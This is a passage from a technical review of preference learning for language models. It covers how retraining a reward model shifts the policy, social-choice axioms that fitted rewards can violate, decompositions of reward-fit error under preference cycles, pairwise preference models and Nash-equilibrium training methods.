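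To see the difference that foresight makes, suppose a response is described by one number y and its true reward is 10 · exp(−0.3(y − 3.46)²), which peaks at y = 3.46. The reward model is w · y, and the policy maximizes w · y − 0.1y², which gives y = 5w. These values come from a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues. They prove that, under mild conditions, small updates to such a linear reward lead to a resting point beyond the peak. Here that point is y = 4.99, where the true reward is 4.98, compared with 10 at the peak. The reward model is exactly right about that response but wrong about how reward changes around it, so the policy does not move back toward the peak. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable because the fit is optimal for the data it produces, but they warn that it need not be the best point overall.

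An exact refit in each round would make matters worse. From y = 4, the policy would jump to 11.5 and then almost to 0. Optimizing the policy with the refit taken into account would give y = 3.35 and a true reward of 9.96.

Foresight works here because the refitted reward equals the true reward at the policy's response. More generally, if a reward model includes a free constant and developers fit it by squared error to the true rewards of the policy's own responses, its errors on those responses average to zero. Choosing the policy that will have the highest average learned reward after the refit therefore also maximizes the average true reward, even when the reward model is too simple. This argument doesn't extend to pairwise votes, because they can't determine the constant.

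### Tests of the correction

Gauthier and colleagues add the missing term to the policy's objective and call the method foresighted policy optimization (FPO). Inverting H is too expensive for large models, so they replace it with the identity matrix and g with the gradient at y. For squared error, the correction becomes

−(r(y) − r*(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where r* is the true reward. It lowers the score of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. This "relaxed" version requires the true reward. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its last update.

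In a simulation with ten-dimensional responses, the reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Ordinary RLHF first approached the best response and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO converged to it. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this collapse in ordinary RLHF, and keeping all earlier training data brought its policy close to the best response. The collapse therefore came partly from using a reward model that was too small and no longer training it on earlier data.

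The assumption of strong convexity did not hold for the smaller network. Gauthier and colleagues computed the Hessian at 81 points during training and found negative curvature at every one. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one using H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports using the relaxed correction, which takes less computation. But where the curvature is negative, the formula with H⁻¹ no longer describes how a minimum moves.

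The language-model test used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 500 steps. The reward model was frozen except for its final linear layer, so its loss was convex, and a ridge penalty would make it strongly convex. Another model then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 |
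| Lookahead FPO against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The relaxed version had an advantage that developers normally lack, because it used the simulated annotator's preferences to choose training responses. The lookahead version didn't use them, but the evidence for its lead is weak (p = 0.029 in a one-sided test, or about 0.06 in a two-sided one). The simulated annotator also favored text to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigned high probability. FPO may therefore have won partly by keeping the policy close to the starting model. The tests don't compare FPO with the starting model itself.

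### Dependence on the solver and on the data

A strongly convex loss removes one kind of instability. The same votes always produce the same reward model, whatever the random seed or solver, as long as the solver runs to convergence. Neural networks and convex losses with flat directions don't guarantee this.

Even with a unique optimum in each round, feedback between policy and data can make the result depend on chance again. In the cycle with a replaced reference, a small difference between two policies near equal shares grows by about 15% per round, or tenfold in 16 rounds. Two developers with identical solvers but slightly different samples of votes could end up with very different policies.

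A fixed reference, a stronger KL penalty, smaller updates and keeping old data all reduce this feedback, and all of them can be used with neural networks too. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge even when the loss is not convex in the parameters, under a different limit on how strongly the data depend on the model.

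## A linear reward fitted to people who disagree

Most of the results so far assume that annotators share one true reward and that their disagreements are noise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each person a separate reward. It proves that a single linear reward, fitted to everyone's choices with a convex loss, can rank one response above another even when every person prefers the second. More votes or a better solver would not prevent this. Later work shows that linearity is only part of the cause, because more flexible rewards can fail in the same way and linear rewards can succeed with well-chosen comparisons.

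### Two conditions from voting theory

In this model, called linear social choice, each response has a fixed list of features x, and person i ranks responses by v_i · x. The developer does not know the weights v_i but sees everyone's complete ranking. People make no mistakes, so conflicting votes always reflect real disagreement. The developer fits one weight vector w by minimizing the loss over every person and every pair of responses. With the log loss, this is the Bradley-Terry fit described earlier.

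Ge and colleagues test the fitted reward against two conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, the reward of A is higher than that of B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some linear reward can produce it, the fitted reward produces that ranking.

If each response has its own free reward, the Bradley-Terry fit meets the first condition but not the second. Like DPO with an unrestricted policy, it ranks responses by their win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the Borda rule of voting theory. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A has the higher win rate.

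An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how a fitted reward can go against the majority. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colors by 3 votes to 2. But red wins 7 of its 10 pairwise votes and blue wins 6, so the fit gives red a reward about 0.3 higher than blue's.

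Developers can change the voting rule by changing the data or the loss. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice on each pair, which replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, a ranking of responses by how many others each one beats. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design differentiable losses whose optima match other classical voting rules.

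### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers every convex loss that is either strictly convex or never decreases as the loser's reward rises relative to the winner's. The only other requirement is that some gap between the two rewards gives a lower loss than a gap of zero. For each such loss, they construct people and responses for which the fit violates both conditions.

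The proof begins with three responses, A, B and C, whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose that two thirds of people rank them A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. A linear reward can set the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C to any values, and because the log loss is convex, the best fit makes them equal. The gaps are equal only when the second weight is zero, and the optimum is w = (0.47, 0).

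Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. If the copies are close enough, the best weights barely change. But the copy of C lies slightly to the left of C and slightly above it, and everyone prefers the copy, the majority because they care most about the second feature and the minority because they want less of the first.

The table gives an example with the log loss. The majority's weights are (1, 3), the minority's are (−1, 0), and the fitted weights are about (0.42, 0.09).

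| Response | Features | Reward to the majority | Reward to the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but C has the higher fitted reward. The same error violates majority consistency, because a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking but the fitted one doesn't.

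In the published proof, the majority have weights (1, 1), which would make them prefer C to C′. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains an incorrect but fixable value. A larger second weight, as in the table, is enough to fix it.

A linear reward scores a pair by the difference in its features, so a mistake between near-copies is repeated on any pair that differs in the same direction, however far apart the two responses are. Suppose that two new responses differ by (−2, 1). Both groups prefer the first, the majority by 1 and the minority by 2, but the fitted reward for the first is 0.76 lower.

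### Rules based on majorities

One fix is to apply the loss only to the majority's choice on each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that this ensures majority consistency, but that no rule can ensure Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority and must return a linear reward. For some groups of people, such a rule will reverse a preference they all share.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight of them have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth has the value 1/5 for all four features, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Its linear reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, so no linear reward can rank the ninth response first. For each response that could rank above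 the ninth, they construct preferences for five people that produce the same majorities, but with all five preferring the ninth response to that one.

Their alternative rule therefore also looks at which preferences are unanimous. It considers only linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference, and at least one exists because each person's own ranking qualifies. It then fills the positions from the top. Each position goes to the remaining response that beats the most rivals by majority, among those that some weight vector can place there without disturbing the positions already filled. To check one response, the developer solves a linear program that looks for weights with

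w · (x_a − x_b) ≥ 1 for every pair in which A must rank above B

For m responses, this requires solving on the order of m² linear programs. The rule meets both conditions. It also ranks a response first whenever a majority of people rank it first, and a winning response still wins if someone moves it up in their ranking.

However, two groups that separately produce the same ranking can produce a different one when combined. The rule also determines only an order, and many weight vectors give the same order with different reward gaps. Those gaps affect policy training, so the developer has to choose them on some other basis.

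Abandoning convexity isn't enough to restore Pareto optimality either. Ge and colleagues also consider minimizing the ranking error directly, by choosing the linear ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes. This ranking satisfies majority consistency but can still reverse a unanimous preference.

### Disagreement as a limit on the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the reversal with an example with only one voter. The voter's weights are (0.5, 1), and the responses are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−0.1, 0.1), so the voter ranks them A, C, B. The fitted weights must have length 1.

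| Weights | Angle from the horizontal | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's own, scaled to length 1 | 63° | 0.45 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| Best fit | 3° | 1.00 | 0 | −0.09 | 1.34 |

The best fit ranks B above C, although the voter prefers C. A is about 1 unit away from B and C, which are only 0.14 apart. Turning the weights towards the horizontal greatly improves the predictions for the two comparisons with A and only slightly worsens the prediction for B and C. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length limit to a budget that goes mostly to comparisons with large differences in features.

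A longer weight vector could satisfy all three comparisons. In this example, a norm limit above about 4.3 is enough to rank C above B. A norm bound or ridge penalty, which developers add to ensure a finite optimum, can therefore reverse a preference even when nobody disagrees.

Disagreement has a similar effect without any explicit limit. As in the earlier two-response examples, when each response in a pair gets some votes, the reward gap between them stays finite. If the feature differences of the disputed pairs span the feature space, the weights stay finite too. In the six-response example, people disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs. The remaining pair's features differ by only 0.11, so it has little influence on the fit.

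Hollender and Kraiczy are most interested in cases where the voters are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model judges each pair by each principle. A response could then get a lower reward than another despite being both more helpful and less harmful. Unanimous preferences are common when there are only a few principles. They become rarer as the number of human annotators grows, so the condition applies to fewer pairs.

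### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward, a polynomial of any fixed degree, can still violate both conditions even when the voters are linear. Their result covers every strictly convex, differentiable loss that is bounded below and increasing at zero, including the log loss. For degree d, their example has two features, three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which gives 4 responses for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10.

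The voters disagree about every pair of responses except (0, 0) and (δ, δ), where δ > 0 is small. Two voters value only the first feature and one values only the second, so all three prefer (δ, δ). Hollender and Kraiczy place the other responses so that the best fit to the disputed pairs is the reward −x − y, and no other polynomial of the same degree matches it at all of those responses. The polynomial could curve, but adding the undisputed pair changes the fit only slightly, so it stays almost linear and gives (δ, δ) a lower reward than (0, 0).

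They prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2. For each width, the fit can violate Pareto optimality under some finite bound on the parameters. The construction uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size can fail in the same way.

Linearity alone therefore does not explain the failure, which can occur in any of these classes if the class is too small to give each response its own reward, the voters disagree, and the comparisons give some directions much more influence than others. These proofs fix the class first and then choose responses on which it fails. If the set of responses is fixed instead, a large enough class can give each one its own reward, and the Borda argument then shows that the fitted reward preserves every unanimous preference among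 them. Adding features can have the same effect, although finer features may also expose preference cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) examines this tension. However, the Borda argument covers only responses in the data, and developers use reward models mainly on new ones.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can also keep the linear reward and change the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit is Pareto optimal, even for pairs that nobody compared, if the feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often.

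For the log loss, the reason is short. Let x be a feature difference of length 1, and let q(x) be the share of people who prefer the response it points towards. At the optimum,

average of σ(w · x) x = average of q(x) x

By symmetry, the left side points in the direction of w. On the right side, each person contributes a vector in the direction of v_i, and these vectors all have the same length. So w points in the direction of the average of the v_i after each is scaled to length 1. If v_i · x is positive for everyone, then w · x is positive too, so the fit agrees with every unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy's proof also covers other convex losses. It assumes unlimited comparisons and at least two people whose weights point in different directions.

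When the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are uneven, the fit can still reverse a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example in which two groups of people have nearly opposite preferences and vertical differences are slightly longer than horizontal ones. Lengths can vary without causing this if they follow the same distribution in every direction and for every voter.

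A developer can easily make the feature differences equal in length by dividing each one by its length before fitting. In the six-response example, this changes the weights to about (0.27, 1.14), and the fit then reproduces the majority's ranking. Rescaling isn't guaranteed to work, since the directions are still uneven, and evening them out requires reweighting the comparisons or collecting more of them. Rescaling also makes the fit misspecified when people do share one reward and follow the Bradley-Terry model, because their choices then depend on the full size of each difference.

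A different condition on the data also works. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own weights. If the feature differences are normally distributed around zero, with any covariance, the fitted weights are proportional to

average over people of v_i · E[σ′(v_i · x)]

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and E is the average over comparisons. The slope is never negative, so this is again a weighted average of people's weights, and it can't reverse a unanimous preference.

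But the slope is close to zero for people with strong preferences, so they have little influence on the fit. Suppose that 70% of people value response A 1 unit more than response B, and 30% value it 10 units less. A's average value is 2.3 units lower than B's, but A wins slightly more than 51% of the votes, so the fitted reward is higher for A. This error doesn't come from a restriction on the reward, because there is only one pair and the gap between its two rewards is free to take any value.

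Aouad and colleagues replace the log loss with the ranking error. They prove that this recovers the average preference between responses if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. They also tested the method on simulated people modeled on real users, without imposing that symmetry, and it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The drawback is that the ranking error isn't convex.

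Good comparison data still doesn't ensure majority consistency. Suppose the comparison directions are evenly spread, two thirds of people have weights (1, 0), and one third have (0, 1). The fit points along (2, 1), but majority consistency requires it to point along (1, 0). Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this condition is desirable here, since the required weights would jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as the first group's share fell from 51% to 49%, while the average weights would change only slightly.

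### The smallest departure from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and votes as given and ask how far the reward must depart from linearity to meet both conditions. They give each response c a correction e_c, called slack, so its reward becomes w · x_c + e_c. A linear program then finds the weights and slack that

minimize Σ |e_c|

subject to (w · x_a + e_a) − (w · x_b + e_b) ≥ η whenever a majority prefers A to B

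Here η > 0 is the smallest reward gap that counts as a preference. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because larger weights could make the slack look small. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method drops some pairs but never a unanimous one.

In the earlier example with features 0, 1 and 2, the middle response was best and the high one second. No linear reward can produce that order. With η = 0.1, the program needs a weight of 0.05 and a total slack of 0.15, all of it on the middle response. With the slack added, the rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.1.

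If the total slack is zero, a linear reward can meet all the constraints. A positive total doesn't prove that none can, because η may be larger than any gap a linear reward can achieve on every pair. For m responses, the minimum total slack is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, and in the worst case it is at least half that.

The slack belongs to individual responses, so it can't help to score new ones. For those, a developer has only the weights, and the weights with the least slack may rank badly. Suppose that one voter ranks four responses with features −3, −2, −1 and 60 in the order −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the smallest slack comes with a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive weight reverses only two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective:

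λ Σ max(0, η − w · (x_a − x_b))

This charges the linear part for every pair on which it misses the margin. In the example, λ = 30 makes the weight positive.

They tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground in group discussions. For each topic, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The main test used 500 topics and 768 features from a text-embedding model, with η = 0.00001. The program without the second term needed a total slack of about 0.002. Ordering four statements by slack alone takes 4η, or up to 0.02 for all 500 topics, so the linear part reduced the slack needed by about nine tenths.

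Nasipuri and colleagues then removed the slack and counted how many majority preferences the weights alone reversed. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51% and the full linear program 1.39%. The difference is the 16.12% reduction that they report, in percentage points. The gain was much smaller when they used fewer features:

| Topics | Features | All pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | All pairs reversed, linear program | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, linear program |
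|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 23.4% | 14.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 25 | 31.3% | 28.0% | 14.9% | 13.7% |

These figures describe the votes used to fit the methods. With 768 weights and about 3,000 pairs, a low error may partly reflect overfitting, and the paper gives no results for new topics. The linear program also directly targets the quantity in the table, while the log loss depends on the size of each majority.

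Nasipuri and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry weights between −1 and 1 as well, the kind of limit that caused the reversal in the one-voter example. This limit affects the linear program far less, because it requires gaps of only 0.00001. They also stopped the Bradley-Terry solver after at most 100 steps, so it may not have reached its optimum.

In five of the eight runs with fewer features, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the linear program did. The program treats a unanimous pair the same as one decided by 3 votes to 2. Without the slack, its weights depend only on which option the majority preferred in each pair, so the impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues applies.

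## Richer features and preferences that no single score can fit

Adding features lets a reward model tell more responses apart. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that this can also make the fit worse when annotators disagree, because finer features expose preference cycles that no single score can fit. They split the error exactly into two parts, and finer features reduce one but can increase the other. However, finer features can't increase the total error when data is unlimited and the scoring function is unrestricted. They report that an intermediate level of detail works best on real data, so this result must have another cause. Other researchers model pairs of responses directly instead of using a single score, which allows for cycles but requires a new training objective for the policy.

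### Lost information and unavoidable disagreement

Write the reward as r(y) = g(φ(y)), where φ(y) lists the features and the scoring head g can be any function of them. Let p be the share of people who prefer y to y′, and let q = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) be the model's prediction. The excess log loss on this pair is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Responses with the same features must get the same reward. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs whose features match those of y and y′. Then

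excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q)

The first term, the embedding loss, is the information the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, is the reward's error in fitting what the features preserve. The split follows from writing log(p/q) as log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/q). Pairs with matching features share the same p̃ and q, so averaging over them replaces the p that multiplies the second logarithm with p̃.

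The agreement cost is zero only if every reward gap equals the log-odds W(y, y′) = log(p̃ / (1 − p̃)). Reward gaps around any three responses add up to zero, so a perfect fit requires

C = W(y₁, y₂) + W(y₂, y₃) + W(y₃, y₁) = 0

for every three responses. This is also sufficient, because the reward r(y) = W(y, y₀), for any fixed response y₀, then reproduces every gap. A majority cycle always violates the condition, but so can preferences without one, for example when odds of 3 to 1 on two pairs don't multiply to 9 to 1 on the third.

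Dong and colleagues turn this into a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (1/18) · average of κC²

Here e is the mean squared difference between p and p̃, and κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs. The second term is positive because the errors in the three gaps must add up to C, so they can't all be small. The bound covers only rewards that don't predict a more lopsided vote than p̃ on any pair.

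### A cycle under coarse and full features

In the paper's example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each response beats the next with probability 2/3.

With only the first feature, the first and third responses look the same. One of them beats the second response 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3 of the time, so p̃ is 1/2 for every pair. A constant reward fits this perfectly. The loss is therefore all lost information, and on each pair it equals

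(2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats

With both features, p̃ equals p and no information is lost. But the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. By symmetry, the best reward is still constant, so the loss is still 0.057.

| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
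| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.018 | 0.060 |

The figures are averages over pairs of different responses, and the last two columns come from the paper's theorems. Refining the features moves the loss from one term to the other without changing the total, but the lower bound still falls by two thirds. A change in the bound is therefore not evidence of a change in the loss. The paper's version of the bound for DPO has 8e instead of 2e, which gives 0.22 for the first row. This is about four times the true loss, so the constant must be wrong.

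### Whether finer features can make the fit worse

If the finer features determine the coarser ones, as they do when a developer adds features and keeps the old ones, then any reward that g can compute from the coarser features is also a function of the finer ones. The set of available rewards can only grow, so the lowest population loss cannot rise. The agreement cost may increase, but by no more than the embedding loss falls. Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest set of features can be suboptimal. When features are only added, the largest set can be suboptimal only for some further reason, and there are three obvious candidates.

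The first is the boundedness condition, which the paper calls mild. Suppose people split evenly between A and B and between B and C, but 90% prefer A to C. If the features distinguish all three responses, the condition requires A and B to have equal rewards, and B and C too, so all three must have the same reward.

| Features | Boundedness condition | Lowest excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B look the same | makes no difference | 0.068 |
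| All three differ | dropped | 0.049 |
| All three differ | imposed | 0.123 |

Finer features improve the fit, but they also change the condition, so a reward that meets it under coarse features may violate it under finer ones.

The second candidate is a restricted head, which can raise the lowest loss only if it cannot give the new features zero weight. Linear heads and neural networks can both give them zero weight.

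The third is finite data, which causes ordinary overfitting. When a model is fit to n comparisons from the three-response cycle, each independent reward gap it estimates adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss on new comparisons. The coarse features require estimating one gap and the full features two. With 100 comparisons, the expected loss is about 0.062 nats for the coarse features and 0.067 for the full ones.

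### The experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on datasets of joke ratings (Jester), rankings of sushi types (Sushi) and people's choices between chatbot answers (MT-Bench). They computed features with pretrained sentence encoders and grouped the items whose reduced features matched. They then fitted one score per group by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05.

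As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was "often" lowest at an intermediate number of features, though for MT-Bench the paper says only that it "may be". The paper plots these results as curves without numerical values, so the size of any rise is unclear.

None of the three candidates explains an intermediate optimum here. Every group has a free score, so the head is unrestricted. The researchers measured the loss on the full dataset they had fitted, so overfitting would not show up in it. They also report no bound on the scores when describing the fit. If each refinement only splits existing groups, the loss of an exact fit cannot increase.

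Two explanations remain for the fitted rewards. Gradient descent may have stopped short of the optimum, which is more likely with many groups because each score then affects fewer pairs, or the groups may not have been nested. In the synthetic data, the groups are nested because each added feature is one more digit of a fixed binary code, but the paper gives no such guarantee for the real datasets. Running the solver to convergence on nested groups would settle the question. For DPO, the researchers averaged a fixed policy's implicit rewards within each group without refitting the policy, so the total can rise.

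They also study training in rounds, in which each new reward shifts the distribution of responses. They prove that the distribution can stop changing only when the reward is constant on the remaining responses, and they call this outcome degenerate. But a policy that always gives the best response also meets this condition.

### Scoring pairs instead of responses

No choice of features removes the 0.057 in the cycle, because it comes from giving each response a single score. A general preference model takes both responses as input and returns the probability that people prefer the first. The simplest design puts both texts into one language model, but ranking 100 responses by comparing every pair takes 4,950 evaluations, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first.

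Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector v with an even number of entries. The log-odds that people prefer y to y′ are

s(y, y′) = (Rv) · v′

where R rotates each successive pair of entries by 90 degrees. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, and 100 responses need only 100 vectors. With two entries and vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from v to v′. Three vectors 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle, and multiplying s by 0.8 gives each response a 2/3 chance of beating the next, so the excess loss is zero. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case v = (r, 1).

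With enough entries, such vectors can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of responses, but no fixed number of entries is enough for every pattern. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that with two entries, no response can beat every member of a cycle. To lose to the same response, the members' vectors must all lie within one half-circle, but the vectors in a cycle must go all the way around the circle. More entries help with some cycles, but for any fixed number there is a cycle whose members cannot all lose to the same response.

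Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic part

Any table of log-odds splits uniquely into a reward part and a cyclic part if the cyclic part must average to zero for each response. A response's reward is then its average log-odds against all the others, and the cyclic part is what no reward can fit. The trained model doesn't separate the two cleanly. The vectors should average to zero in theory, but in one model with vectors of length 1 the average was (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part probably also contained some ordinary quality that a reward could fit.

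These models lose convexity because they multiply one learned vector by another. A developer with frozen features could keep it by using

s(y, y′) = φ(y)ᵀ A φ(y′), with Aᵀ = −A

This is linear in the entries of A, so the log loss is convex. The drawback is the number of weights, about 8.4 million for 4,096 features.

### Accuracy of pair models

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences by judging different pairs on different qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry. A single score can correctly order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle, so Bradley-Terry could not have exceeded 67%.

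On general benchmarks, the advantage was large only for the smaller model on RewardBench. The table gives each method's best result across the vector sizes tested.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | Pair model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% |

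The RewardBench 2 figures come from Huang and colleagues. Their combination of a reward and a cyclic part scored slightly higher on that benchmark, at 57.6% with Gemma and 71.0% with Llama.

Cycles may be rare in such data. In the HelpSteer simulations described earlier, fewer than 2% of the sets of four responses contained a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on both kinds of model. After three rounds, the policies trained with the pair model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four comparisons, but lower win rates in all four after adjusting for length. These policies wrote longer answers, so their higher unadjusted win rates are weak evidence of better quality.

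### A policy that no competitor beats

A pair model has no score to maximize. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because it ties when compared with itself, but by the minimax theorem some policy can guarantee 50%. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. If one response beats every rival, this policy always gives that response. In the earlier example with three colors, it would choose blue, the majority's favorite, whereas the fitted reward favored red. In the three-response cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues connect this to maximal lotteries in voting theory, which also spread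 probability over the members of a cycle.

Munos and colleagues show how such a cycle can come from three types of people, each with a firm view on one pair and no preference on the others. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. When the first type's share passes one third, a different response has the highest Bradley-Terry reward, and a policy that only maximizes reward switches abruptly to it. A KL penalty softens this contrast with the equilibrium. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF would give the highest-reward response a probability of only about 45%.

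The equilibrium has some of the guarantees of a convex fit. The win rate is linear in each policy's probabilities, so with finitely many responses a linear program can find an equilibrium. It may not be unique, since two equally good responses can share the probability in any proportion. Munos and colleagues prove that a KL penalty on both players makes it unique. Neither property carries over to the weights of a language model. A unique equilibrium may still not be the policy a developer wants. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that no smooth and learnable mapping of preferences can guarantee in general that the unique equilibrium matches a chosen target policy, even under the Bradley-Terry model.

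### Reaching the equilibrium

The obvious method is self-play, in which each new policy maximizes its win rate against the last one, minus a KL penalty for moving away from it. IPO made the same update in the earlier cycle example when its reference was replaced each round, and the policy swung further and further from equal shares. Each policy still beat the one before it, so a series of such wins doesn't show that training is converging.

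Standard guarantees for self-play apply to the average of all policies so far. For a version that uses log-odds instead of win rates, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of T policies comes within order 1/√T of equilibrium if the steps are small enough. To use that average, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each answer.

Two methods make the latest policy converge instead. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. After T steps, the KL divergence between the penalized equilibrium and the policy is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. At τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps.

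*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights update, a method that needs no penalty. Its distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, provided that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The three-response cycle meets this condition. Adding a fourth response that loses to the other three violates it, and most possible texts are bad answers like that fourth response.

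### Nash methods in practice

Munos and colleagues trained summarization policies and had PaLM 2 compare them. The recent review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites their best result, a 59.8% win rate for Nash-MD over RLHF. That was the highest rate among six mixture settings, and the lowest was 28.4%. Plain self-play won 48.9%. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair because the two methods used different learned preference models.

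*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test, a re-implementation of the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which runs DPO in rounds. In each round, a language model rates the policy's responses along with one from a stronger teacher model, and the policy is trained on pairs with clearly different ratings. Over three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

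These gains are little evidence about cycles, because each response gets a single numerical rating, which, like a reward, cannot represent a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also acknowledge that the convergence guarantee does not apply to the practical version. In a separate set of runs, removing the teacher's responses, removing the pairs kept from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs in which the teacher won lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

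Every result comes from a single run. GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, which can favor policies trained on its own answers. When open models replaced GPT-4o as teachers, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%.
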